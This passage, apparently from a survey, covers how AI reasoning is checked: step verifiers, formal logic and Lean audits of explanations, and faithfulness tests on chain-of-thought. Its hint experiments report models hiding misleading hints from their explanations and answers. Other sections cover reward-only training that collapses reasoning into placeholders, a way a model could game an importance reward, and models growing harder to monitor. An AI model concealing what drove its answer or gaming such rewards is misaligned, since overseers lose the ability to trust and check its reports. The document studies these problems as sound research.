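| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

All four did worse on harder problems. The drop was smallest for o1-mini, which was trained to reason at length before it answers. Math-Shepherd's training labels are estimates of how often a step leads to the right final answer. This method fails when a solution reaches the right answer despite an error or by luck. The second verifier used the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected.

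These models are long out of date, but the advantage of step labels has persisted. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses ProcessBench, and the best verifier in its comparison was trained on a large amount of step-level data. A verifier that relied on pseudo-labels, which a program infers without human step labels, did very badly.

More recent figures for agreement between language models and people are high, as with the judges in *ARCHE*, but they come from narrower tasks. *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) compared Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, with two people and reported kappa values of 0.82 and 0.85. The model and the people judged whether deliberately damaged reasoning was still coherent, meaning a recognizable attempt at the problem, which they could do without working out whether the reasoning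 was right.

### When another model follows the reasoning

The main experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues tests what reasoning does to another model that reads it. A *sender* writes out its reasoning for a question, and a *receiver* then answers the same question with that text in its prompt. They define three measures, all as percentages:

- *Verifiability* is the share of all questions on which the receiver gives the same answer as the sender.
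- *Correctability* is the share of the receiver's own wrong answers that become right after it reads the sender's reasoning.
- *Deceptiveness* is the share of the receiver's own right answers that become wrong after it reads reasoning that the sender has deliberately corrupted.

The last two use only questions that all the senders answered correctly. The table shows averages over the 28 sender-receiver pairs formed from four senders and seven receivers.

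| Questions | Verifiability | Correctability | Deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 96.6 | 73.2 | 49.2 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 96.0 | 73.4 | 40.4 |
| ARC (science) | 81.9 | 64.0 | 27.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5 | 74.0 | 29.9 |

One receiver, Mistral-7B, accounts for about half the gap between arithmetic and the other questions. It matched the sender on 97 percent of GSM8K questions but only 33 percent of CommonsenseQA questions. Without it, the CommonsenseQA average would be about 88 percent.

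Verifiability measures how often the receiver's answer matches the sender's, not whether anyone has verified the reasoning. Suppose a sender answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the receiver adopts every answer. Verifiability is 100 percent, even though 20 of the shared answers are wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues deliberately include such cases because agreement on a wrong answer is good evidence that the text conveyed its conclusion, but that agreement is misleading for a user who wants to know whether the conclusion is true.

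The receivers are prompted to answer "using the logic provided", which makes agreement more likely. They may also agree without using the reasoning, since most of them could already answer most of the science and commonsense questions alone.

The results for corrupted reasoning show that the receivers did little checking. They agreed with the sender most often on GSM8K, where they also gave up the largest share of right answers. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, was misled more often than Phi-4, with 14 billion, on all four sets, so a larger receiver was not necessarily safer.

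The exact percentages for correctability and deceptiveness should be read with some caution. Working alone, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got only 50 of 757 ARC questions right, while guessing among four options would get about 189. It may have had trouble with the answer format rather than the science. If so, some of its "corrected" answers were not corrections of its reasoning. One sender, DeepSeek-R1, often refused to corrupt its reasoning and returned a correct version, which lowers measured deceptiveness. Of the 925 corrupted texts on which all three annotators agreed, about a quarter were incoherent, so some receivers may have been confused rather than persuaded.

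## Checking explanations with formal logic

The receivers in the experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues gave up right answers because they accepted the reasoning they read. Given premises and a conclusion in formal notation, a logic program computes whether the conclusion follows, regardless of how convincing the original wording was. The difficulty is translating ordinary sentences into that notation.

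### How a solver checks a step

To test formal entailment, a program assumes that the premises are true and the conclusion is false, then searches for a situation that fits both assumptions. If there is none, the conclusion follows.

The usual notation is *first-order logic*, which describes things by their properties and relations and can express claims about all or some of them. The program is usually an *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver*. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes such solvers as deciding whether any choice of objects, properties and relations makes a formula true. These solvers also have built-in methods for subjects such as arithmetic.

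Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, give an example from P-FOLIO, a set of logic problems with derivations written by people. Three of its premises matter here:

- LG34 is equipped in the lab: LabMonitor(LG34)
- All monitors equipped in the lab are cheaper than their original prices: for every x, LabMonitor(x) ⇒ Discounted(x)
- If a monitor is cheaper than its original price, its resolution is 1080p: for every x, Discounted(x) ⇒ 1080p(x)

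The statement to be judged is that LG34 does not have a resolution of 1080p, and the recorded answer is "false". The derivation has two steps. Step 1 cites the first two premises and concludes that LG34 is cheaper than its original price. Step 2 cites step 1 and the third premise, and concludes that LG34 has a resolution of 1080p.

To check step 1, the solver receives the two cited premises and the opposite of the conclusion:

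LabMonitor(LG34)

for every x, LabMonitor(x) ⇒ Discounted(x)

not Discounted(LG34)

Applying the rule to LG34 gives Discounted(LG34), which contradicts the last line. No situation satisfies all three lines, so step 1 follows. Step 2 passes the same way and establishes the recorded answer. If step 1 had cited only the rule, it would have failed, because the solver could have found a situation in which LG34 is not in the lab and sells at full price.

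The English premise only places LG34 in the lab. The translation into notation adds that LG34 is a monitor, which most readers would assume without noticing. Step 1 would fail without this addition.

The test also goes wrong if the premises contradict each other. Suppose another premise stated that LG34 sells at its original price. No situation would then fit all the premises, so none would fit them combined with the opposite of a conclusion, whatever that conclusion was. The solver would "prove" any conclusion, including both that LG34 has a resolution of 1080p and that it doesn't. Logicians call this the *principle of explosion*. Ansari and Liza therefore have the solver first check that the cited premises can all be true together, and they don't count a step as supported if they can't.

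A solver may also fail to give an answer. *FOL-Traces* (2025) explains that an algorithm can confirm every valid formula of first-order logic but can't always identify an invalid one. This was not a problem for P-FOLIO, where Z3, a widely used solver, answered every query within its five-second limit.

### Human explanations judged as proofs

In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas applied the formal standard to explanations that people had written or assembled. They sampled 100 explanations each from the WorldTree, QASC and e-SNLI datasets. In e-SNLI, crowd workers explain why one sentence follows from another. Annotators with research experience in the field translated the explanations into first-order logic and judged whether the conclusions followed. The table gives the percentage of explanations in each of five classes.

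| Verdict | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, every premise needed | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.4 | 20.4 |
| Valid, some premises redundant | 26.5 | 7.8 | 31.4 | 21.9 |
| Plausible premise missing | 38.8 | 21.6 | 17.6 | 26.0 |
| Logical error | 6.1 | 17.6 | 9.8 | 11.2 |
| No discernible argument | 16.3 | 35.3 | 9.8 | 20.5 |

On average, 42.3 percent of the explanations were valid. QASC did worst, with 25.5 percent valid and 74.5 percent invalid. (The paper's running text gives the invalid share as 62.74 percent, which doesn't match the classes in its table.) e-SNLI did best, partly because its problems are easier. For example, one explanation is just "A violin is an instrument", which is enough to infer that a woman playing the violin is playing an instrument.

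One of QASC's logically invalid explanations is that chordates belong to the vertebrates because both groups have a closed circulatory system. Two groups can share a feature without one being part of the other. The answer is also backwards, since vertebrates are a group within the chordates.

The percentages are less precise than they look. Two annotators independently classified 20 explanations from each dataset and agreed on about 72 percent of them, a figure not corrected for chance agreement. Every percentage also matches a whole-number count out of 49 for WorldTree and out of 51 for the other two datasets, so the results appear to rest on about 50 explanations per dataset instead of 100. If 13 of 51 QASC explanations were valid, the true share could plausibly be from 16 to 39 percent.

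The annotators also looked for questions that have more than one plausible answer and an explanation that gives no reason to prefer the recorded one. These made up 27 percent of the WorldTree sample and 49 percent of the QASC sample. In one QASC question about what plants require for reproduction, the recorded answer is animals, because plants need their seeds dispersed and animals probably disperse them. But the other options include energy, nutrients and sunlight, which plants arguably require as well. Even a valid proof of one answer wouldn't help a student see why the others are wrong.

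### The missing premise about bean plants

A WorldTree question asks which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment. The answer is seed type. The explanation has six facts, three of which carry the argument:

1. The seed type of a plant is an inherited characteristic.
2. Inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired characteristics.
3. An organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics.

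Facts 1 and 2 show that seed type is not acquired. Fact 3 has the form

acquired(trait) ⇒ the environment affects the trait

and therefore implies nothing about traits that aren't acquired. The argument needs the reverse:

the environment affects the trait ⇒ acquired(trait)

In other words, the environment must affect *only* acquired characteristics. Valentino and colleagues accept this reading because everyday generalizations often leave the direction of an implication unclear.

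Even then, the conclusion doesn't follow. The explanation is about what the environment affects, but the question is about what *changes* in the environment affect. To connect them, one has to add a premise such as:

a change in the environment affects the trait ⇒ the environment affects the trait

This addition makes the argument valid, so the annotators classified the explanation as missing a plausible premise. A less charitable annotator might have taken fact 3 as written and classified it as a logical error, a class that includes reversed implications. The classification therefore depends on human judgement even though the standard is formal.

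### Faulty references or ordinary explanations?

These results may mean that the reference explanations are faulty. Researchers use them to train and score models, so a model may learn to skip the same steps, or lose points for including them. The chordate example also shows that people can approve an explanation that looks coherent but is wrong.

People normally leave out what their audience already knows, and Valentino and colleagues attribute many of the missing premises to this habit. A pupil who asks about bean plants would learn nothing from the premise that connects "environment" to "changes in the environment". Adding every such premise would make explanations longer and probably harder to follow.

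The five classes allow a rough test of this defence. If explanations with a plausible missing premise count as acceptable, the acceptable share rises to 78 percent for WorldTree and 80 percent for e-SNLI, but only to 47 percent for QASC. Unstated shared knowledge can account for most of WorldTree's failures, but for less than a third of QASC's. Strict annotators may explain some of the remaining failures. They found no discernible argument in the explanation about seeds and animals, although many readers would accept it as a reason why plants need animals.

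The crowd workers who judged chains for eQASC used a more lenient standard. They were told that the chain about black objects and sunlight was acceptable, though it reverses an implication much as the bean-plant explanation does, and that the one about limestone was not. They were asked to tell harmless gaps from harmful ones, which is what a teacher or an ordinary user needs. The formal method requires someone to write down what fills each gap, which is more useful when the reader is a program or can't be trusted to fill the gap correctly.

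### Auditing the derivations in P-FOLIO

P-FOLIO is better suited to a formal check than QASC or WorldTree because its writers recorded which premises or earlier steps each step depends on. The dataset supplies logical notation for the premises and conclusions, but the steps are only in English. Ansari and Liza had o3-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, translate the steps and then ran Z3 on the results. They instructed the model to transcribe each step exactly, including any mistakes, because correcting a bad step during translation would help it pass.

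Of the 871 problems that had a derivation, 386 were kept. Most of the others were excluded because of the dataset's own notation. Of 763 problems with a definite answer and notation that a program could parse, 354 had premises that did not entail the recorded answer. Many of the causes were clerical, such as a conclusion that used a symbol missing from the premises.

Of the 386 derivations, 202 (52.3 percent) passed, meaning that every translated step followed from what it cited and the derivation established the recorded answer. Of the 1,514 steps, 143 had no usable translation. Z3 tested 1,305 steps, and 230 of them failed.

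Ansari and Liza then retested the 230 failed steps with all the original premises available, and 191 of them now followed. One of these concludes that some German politician was a member of both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The reasoning is fine, but the writer cited the premise that Heinrich Schmidt was a member of both without citing the premise that he was a German politician.

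The remaining 39 steps didn't follow from the full premises either. Ansari and Liza inspected them by hand and found three causes:

- **Reasoning errors (21 steps).** A premise states that a song by Harry Styles is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The writer concluded that it is neither. "Not both" doesn't imply "neither", although in this case everyone knows that the song isn't medieval.
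- **Translation errors (11 steps).** The dataset's notation treats "Wildfeed" as a property that a program can have. The model treated it as the name of a particular program, so its formula no longer matched the premise.
- **Annotation errors (7 steps).** A premise describes Bob as a businessman, but the dataset's notation records only that he is a business person. The step "Bob is a businessman" therefore failed.

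Nearly half of the derivations failed, but only 21 of the 1,305 tested steps (1.6 percent) contained a reasoning error. The failure rate is therefore a poor measure of how well people reason. It matters more to anyone who uses the derivations to score a model, because a model that correctly cites both premises about Schmidt would not match the reference.

A step can also pass because of a bad translation. Ansari and Liza checked 50 of the 1,075 passing steps and found that 46 were translated faithfully, which puts the share among all passing steps at roughly 81 to 97 percent. Three of the other four translations stated more than the original sentence. This is usually harmless for the step itself, since if the stronger claim follows, the weaker one does too, but a later step might rely on the added part. The fourth changed the meaning and could have let a bad step through. The audit didn't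 cover the 191 steps that followed only from the full premises, so the translator's overall error rate is unknown.

### Steps written by language models

FoVer, a 2025 system by Pei, Du and Jin, translates reasoning texts with the help of a language model and checks them with Z3. According to Ansari and Liza, its developers also used it to find annotation errors. Another system called FoVer, described in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025), avoids the translation problem by starting from tasks that are already in formal notation. It uses Z3 and the theorem prover Isabelle to label each step as right or wrong. These labels are used to train process reward models, so nobody has to mark the steps by hand.

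Reasoning in ordinary prose requires more work because so much of it is unstated. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, had a language model supply the missing premises. For each step, their system does the following:

1. It translates the step into logical notation.
2. It uses Z3 to check whether the step contradicts, or already follows from, what has been established.
3. If neither is the case, it asks a language model for premises from the source text or common sense that would support the step.
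4. It discards any premise that contradicts what has been established, then tests the step again.

In one example, Charlie was born in 2005, and a step states that he is at most 18 in 2023. The system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, and the step then follows. A reader can inspect this premise, which the original reasoning left out.

If the step had claimed that Charlie is at most 15, Z3 would find it unsupported by this premise alone but not contradictory, because a person who is at most 18 can also be at most 15. Feng and colleagues write that the system would report a contradiction, but that would require another premise setting a minimum age above 15. Such mistakes are easy to make when reading logic informally, which is a good reason to run the solver.

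The team tested the system on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. ProofWriter contains artificial puzzles made of facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions, and SARA has questions about tax law. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three.

| Questions | Right answers overall | Reasoning that passes | Right answers among passes | Right answers among failures |
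|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

A pass strongly predicts a correct answer on ProofWriter, whose sentences are already close to logical notation. Feng and colleagues' description of a pass as a strong predictor fits BioASQ less well, where answers whose reasoning passed were only about four percentage points more likely to be right than answers whose reasoning failed. Most reasoning failed on all three datasets, usually because the system found no adequate support for a step. When the team turned off the supply of premises, the share that passed fell to 3.3 percent or less.

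A false premise among those supplied can also make a bad step pass. Another language model judged 84 to 93 percent of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the question set. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their system can prove the translated reasoning follows from the premises, but not that the premises or the translation are correct.

They also showed the model its errors and asked it to revise its reasoning. On ProofWriter, the share of reasoning that passed the check rose from 45 to 60 percent, while the share of correct answers fell slightly, from 75.8 to 74.1 percent. On the other two datasets, the pass rate rose by 8 and 10 percentage points and the share of correct answers by about 1 point. Revision mostly improved the model's ability to write reasoning that passes, with little effect on its answers, though this may still help someone who wants to inspect the steps.

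*Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes another way to deal with bad translations. If the prover's verdict on the conclusion contradicts the known answer, the system translates the text again, up to a fixed number of attempts. This removes some mistakes, but it can also accept a wrong translation that happens to give the expected verdict. It can't help when the answer is unknown.

### Steps in Lean

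Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. *Safe* (2025), which is unrelated to Kwon and colleagues' SAFE system, uses it to check solutions to mathematics problems. If a step transforms an inequality, the original becomes the premise of a Lean statement and the new one the goal. The model that translates the steps into Lean can also mark a step as not needing a check or as too hard for Lean, so some steps may remain unchecked. ForEx, a 2026 system by Huang and colleagues, uses Lean to check language models' explanations of logical fallacies and compares the verdicts with human labels.

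A model can also write the formal steps itself. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), each step names the premises it uses, the rule it applies and one new conclusion in Lean's notation. A program can check these steps, but the check doesn't establish that the model used them to reach its answer, because the instructions have it reason freely before listing them. The paper nevertheless presents the format as enforcing faithful reasoning.

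Lean can check a proof, but not whether the statement it proves has the intended meaning. For studying this problem, *FaithformBench* (2026) provides 102,272 Lean translations of 25,568 reasoning steps. A language model had altered half of the steps, so a good translator has to preserve the meaning of each step, even if a different statement would make more sense.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. A careless Lean version uses natural numbers instead. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that version is false.

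An expert can spot this immediately, but other statements are much harder to check. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

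Once people have confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, a proof in Lean can settle whether a theorem is correct without helping anyone understand why. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof, which several independent checkers had accepted. But Alpöge did not release a paper explaining the proof in ordinary language, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Two months earlier, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026) had insisted that solving problems is only a means to "conceptual understanding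 and insight". DeMillo and Lipton (2026) similarly argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a result becomes shared knowledge only after people have read, criticized and absorbed it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied to the medallists in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed, and that it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI system's proofs. Even on that view, people still have to interpret a proof after Lean has accepted it.

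## Interventions that test whether the model uses the steps it writes

Whether a Lean proof or an ordinary argument is valid doesn't depend on how its author found it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the 1. This explanation is valid and easy to check, but it left out part of the computation. When the researchers traced what happened inside the model, they found that it also relied on something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60.

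Entailer's proofs determine its choice of answer by design, but nothing ensures that a general language model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. Because tracing a model's internal computation is difficult, researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the question or the written reasoning and seeing what happens to the answer.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

One approach is to give the model a bad reason for choosing an answer and check whether its explanation mentions that reason. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with multiple-choice questions. They put worked examples in the prompt and reordered the options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the new question too. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and the explanations argued for the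 chosen option without ever mentioning the pattern. (Elsewhere in their paper, 36 percent is the share of answers that changed, which is a different quantity.)

In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models by putting a suggested answer in the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. They describe a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote several steps, found a cosine of 0.8, noted that 4/5 is 0.8, and concluded that the answer was 4. A reader could catch that error by checking the steps, but could not if the model had found a better argument for the hinted answer.

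In another 2025 study, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason at length. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 differ by 20 points, so the rate probably depends heavily on which hints are used and what counts as a mention.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on whether one reads its thinking or only its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4 percent of them, the model acknowledged the hint in the thinking it wrote before its answer but not in the answer itself. In 11.8 percent it acknowledged the hint in neither, and in 0.5 percent only in the answer. The models therefore acknowledged the hint in their thinking in about 88 percent of cases, but in their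 answers in only about a third.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports an even wider gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged hints in 93 percent of its thinking texts but in none of its answers. These figures come from a keyword search and are only indicative, because a model can mention a hint without relying on it. In the same study, models were less likely to acknowledge hints that exert social pressure than hints that involve breaking a rule.

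### Incomplete or unfaithful?

If adding a hint makes a model switch to the hinted answer, an explanation that omits the hint is incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this doesn't make the explanation unfaithful. Suppose a hint in favour of Selmoor leads a model to write that Selmoor's town hall dates from 1804 instead of 1904. The model then compares the dates it has written and answers Selmoor. The written reasoning produced the answer, but it doesn't show why the date was wrong. Using a method that separates direct from indirect effects, Zaman and Srivastava found that hints can influence answers through reasoning that never mentions them.

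Researchers tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a hint changed a model's answer, the explanation omitted the hint at least 80 percent of the time on every set of questions. The researchers then replaced these explanations with three dots. This changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings, and 60 percent in one, so some of the explanations had affected the answer even though they omitted the hint.

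They also generated many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 mentions the hint. When the hint was presented as a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90 percent for one model and below 50 percent for the other two. They take the increase with more attempts as a sign that single explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a high figure is easy to reach. If each explanation has only a 10 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

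1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.81

A user normally sees one explanation, which in this example would omit the hint nine times out of ten. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or was a pattern of black squares marking the correct options. The omission is a problem for someone who needs to know if a professor's opinion decided the answer, whether the explanation is called incomplete or unfaithful.

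### Cutting the reasoning short or adding a mistake

Hint experiments reveal what an explanation leaves out. To test whether the model uses the steps it writes, researchers change those steps, much as others removed marked sentences from a source text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning averaged about four sentences.

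One test cuts the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and makes the model answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences didn't change the outcome. In another test, a language model puts a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continues from there. For example, a problem states that 30 percent of a population own a TV and that 24 percent of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied these to get 7.2 percent. When the edited reasoning gave the second figure as 20 percent, the model calculated 6 percent and, since that wasn't an option, chose 4.67 percent. It followed the altered reasoning even though the correct figure was still in the question.

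The table shows results for five of the eight sets. The last two columns are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or added a mistake.

| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
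| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied on its reasoning most for algebra, where it did badly without reasoning, and hardly at all for easy science questions. But relying on reasoning did not always help much. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

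Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways that written reasoning might help regardless of its meaning. A model might benefit just from processing more text, but replacing the reasoning with dots gave no better accuracy than leaving it out. A model might also encode information in its choice of words, but paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. These results apply to the model they tested. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models, particularly ones trained for it, solved more problems when given meaningless filler.

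On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger one did. On addition problems, models relied less on their written reasoning as they got larger and as the sums got easier. More capable models can do more without writing anything down, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short would then change fewer answers, even if the reasoning were as good as before.

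A model's answer can depend more on some kinds of written reasoning than on others. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied the same tests to models that split a question into smaller ones. Corrupting these models' reasoning changed the answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought.

### Text the model doesn't need can still be true

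A written step can be true even if the model doesn't rely on it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that explains why the square root of 144 is 12. It still answers 12 if someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", perhaps because it has memorized the answer. But the step is true, and it is the best reason to accept the answer.

A model can rely heavily on its written steps even when they are false, as in the TV problem, where it followed a false statement to a wrong answer. Sometimes the written steps are wrong but the answer is right. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 to calculate the perimeter, without mentioning the correction. A reader can tell from the text alone that this answer didn't come from the steps as written.

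If researchers delete a step and the answer stays the same, the model may still have used that step in its original answer. Models can often reach an answer in several ways, and when one is blocked, another may take over. A changed answer can also make the step seem more important than it is, because a model may react oddly to reasoning that stops halfway, even if it normally makes little use of the missing part. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that combines corrupted steps with measurements of the model's internal states to separate a real breakdown in reasoning from a superficial change in output.

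### Measuring importance and sufficiency

A model can also rely on text that nobody else can follow. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) therefore measured verifiability and causal importance separately, and tested how they change when training rewards only correct answers.

The *causal importance of reasoning* measures how much the model's confidence in its final answer changes as it gets more of its reasoning:

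importance = [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)] / T

The reasoning consists of T tokens, which are words or parts of words. p_k is the probability of the final answer when the model has only the first k tokens, and p_T is the probability when it has all of them. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For two probabilities p and q of the same answer, it is

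JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for equal probabilities and at most 1.

For example, suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes three lines. To keep the example short, treat each line as one token:

1. 17 × 20 = 340
2. 17 × 4 = 68
3. 340 + 68 = 408

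If the probability of 408 is 0.10 after the first line, 0.50 after the second and 0.90 after the third, the divergences are 0.53, 0.15 and 0:

importance = (0.53 + 0.15 + 0) / 3 = 0.23

If a second model writes the same correct arithmetic but gives 408 a probability of 0.90 after each line, its importance is 0.

The *sufficiency of reasoning* measures whether the text makes sense without the question. A program deletes the model's answer from the reasoning, then a second language model, the verifier, follows the remaining text to an answer, once with the question and once without it. An explanation scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, and the scores are averaged across explanations. The three lines above score 1 because the verifier can calculate 408 from them with or without the question, even after 408 is deleted. If the reasoning had instead been "Multiply by the tens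 and the units separately, then add," the verifier might still get 408 with the question, but without it there would be no numbers to multiply, so the score would be 0.

Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test. An explanation can pass with necessary steps missing, because the verifier can fill them in. It can also pass if it leads clearly to a wrong answer, since the score only compares the verifier's two answers. A low score is therefore stronger evidence of unclear reasoning than a high score is of clear reasoning.

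### Training that rewards only the answer

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, separately on each of 40 tasks, including geometry, puzzles and operations on grids of numbers. A program rewarded the model based only on its answer. By the end of training, importance had fallen on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, importance was below 0.1, so the model's answer was practically fixed before it started to reason.

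In some cases the reasoning shrank to a vague plan or a restatement of the task. Llama 3.2-3B, a similar model, was an extreme case. After training, its reasoning on a number puzzle called futoshiki consisted of the words "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

To find out whether the reasoning had helped, Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the model to answer directly. On tasks where importance and sufficiency had both ended below 0.15, the copies that reasoned were about 5 points less accurate on average than those that didn't. They were 18 points more accurate on tasks where at least one measure ended higher. Low scores on both measures therefore seem to identify tasks on which reasoning didn't help this model.

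Training on answers doesn't always have this effect. Both measures reliably improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On difficult competition mathematics, importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent. Rewarding correct answers alone can improve a model's reasoning when the model has to reason to get them.

The researchers found two ways to improve it on the other tasks. For the first, they selected eight tasks with importance and sufficiency close to 0 and had o3-mini write worked solutions. They briefly trained the model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, without the final answers, then continued with answer-only rewards. The approximate results were:

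| Worked solutions | Importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose from about 30 percent without worked solutions to between 50 and 63 percent with the larger sets. After this training, the model's reasoning for a grid problem listed the grid after each operation, so a reader could check one change at a time.

The other method adds one of the two measures to the reward:

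reward = score for the answer + weight × importance or sufficiency

Rewarding either measure requires no worked solutions, and it generally improved both measures with little effect on accuracy. Like the prover-verifier game, this method rewards reasoning that another model can follow, but it avoids most of the accuracy loss seen in that game. Since a model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, the team also scored sufficiency after deleting paraphrases of the question, and this stricter score improved too.

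A model may also be able to exploit the importance reward by keeping the answer improbable until the last line of its reasoning. The answer would then depend on the text, but the text might still omit the model's real reasons.

The trained models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and their reasoning was limited to 1,024 tokens. Current reasoning models are far larger and write much more, so these rates may not apply to them. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to give better answers while its reasoning becomes less useful to itself and to others.

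### Does written reasoning explain the answer?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model's answer without further verification. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought also present them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They think a written chain can differ from the model's computation partly because the model processes information along many paths at once, and a single series of sentences can describe only some of them.

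They don't want to abandon written reasoning. They acknowledge the view that a doctor can use a textbook explanation to check a diagnosis, even if the model copied the diagnosis from similar cases. The danger is that the doctor may trust the model on the next patient because its reasoning seemed medically sound.

Their standard is demanding, since it requires a faithful explanation to be sound, affect the answer and disclose all the relevant causes. The explanation of the square root of 144 contains no errors, but it fails because it does not affect the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should instead help an observer predict what the model will do on similar questions. The two papers' conclusions are easier to reconcile than their titles, and Noah Siegel co-wrote both.

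The model in the town hall example, which picks the first town listed but cites the dates, would fail this test. If the towns are listed in the other order, an observer who believes the model's explanation will predict Arnby again, but the model will answer Selmoor. The test doesn't require a planted hint, which Mayne and colleagues consider an advantage because newer models are less easily swayed by hints.

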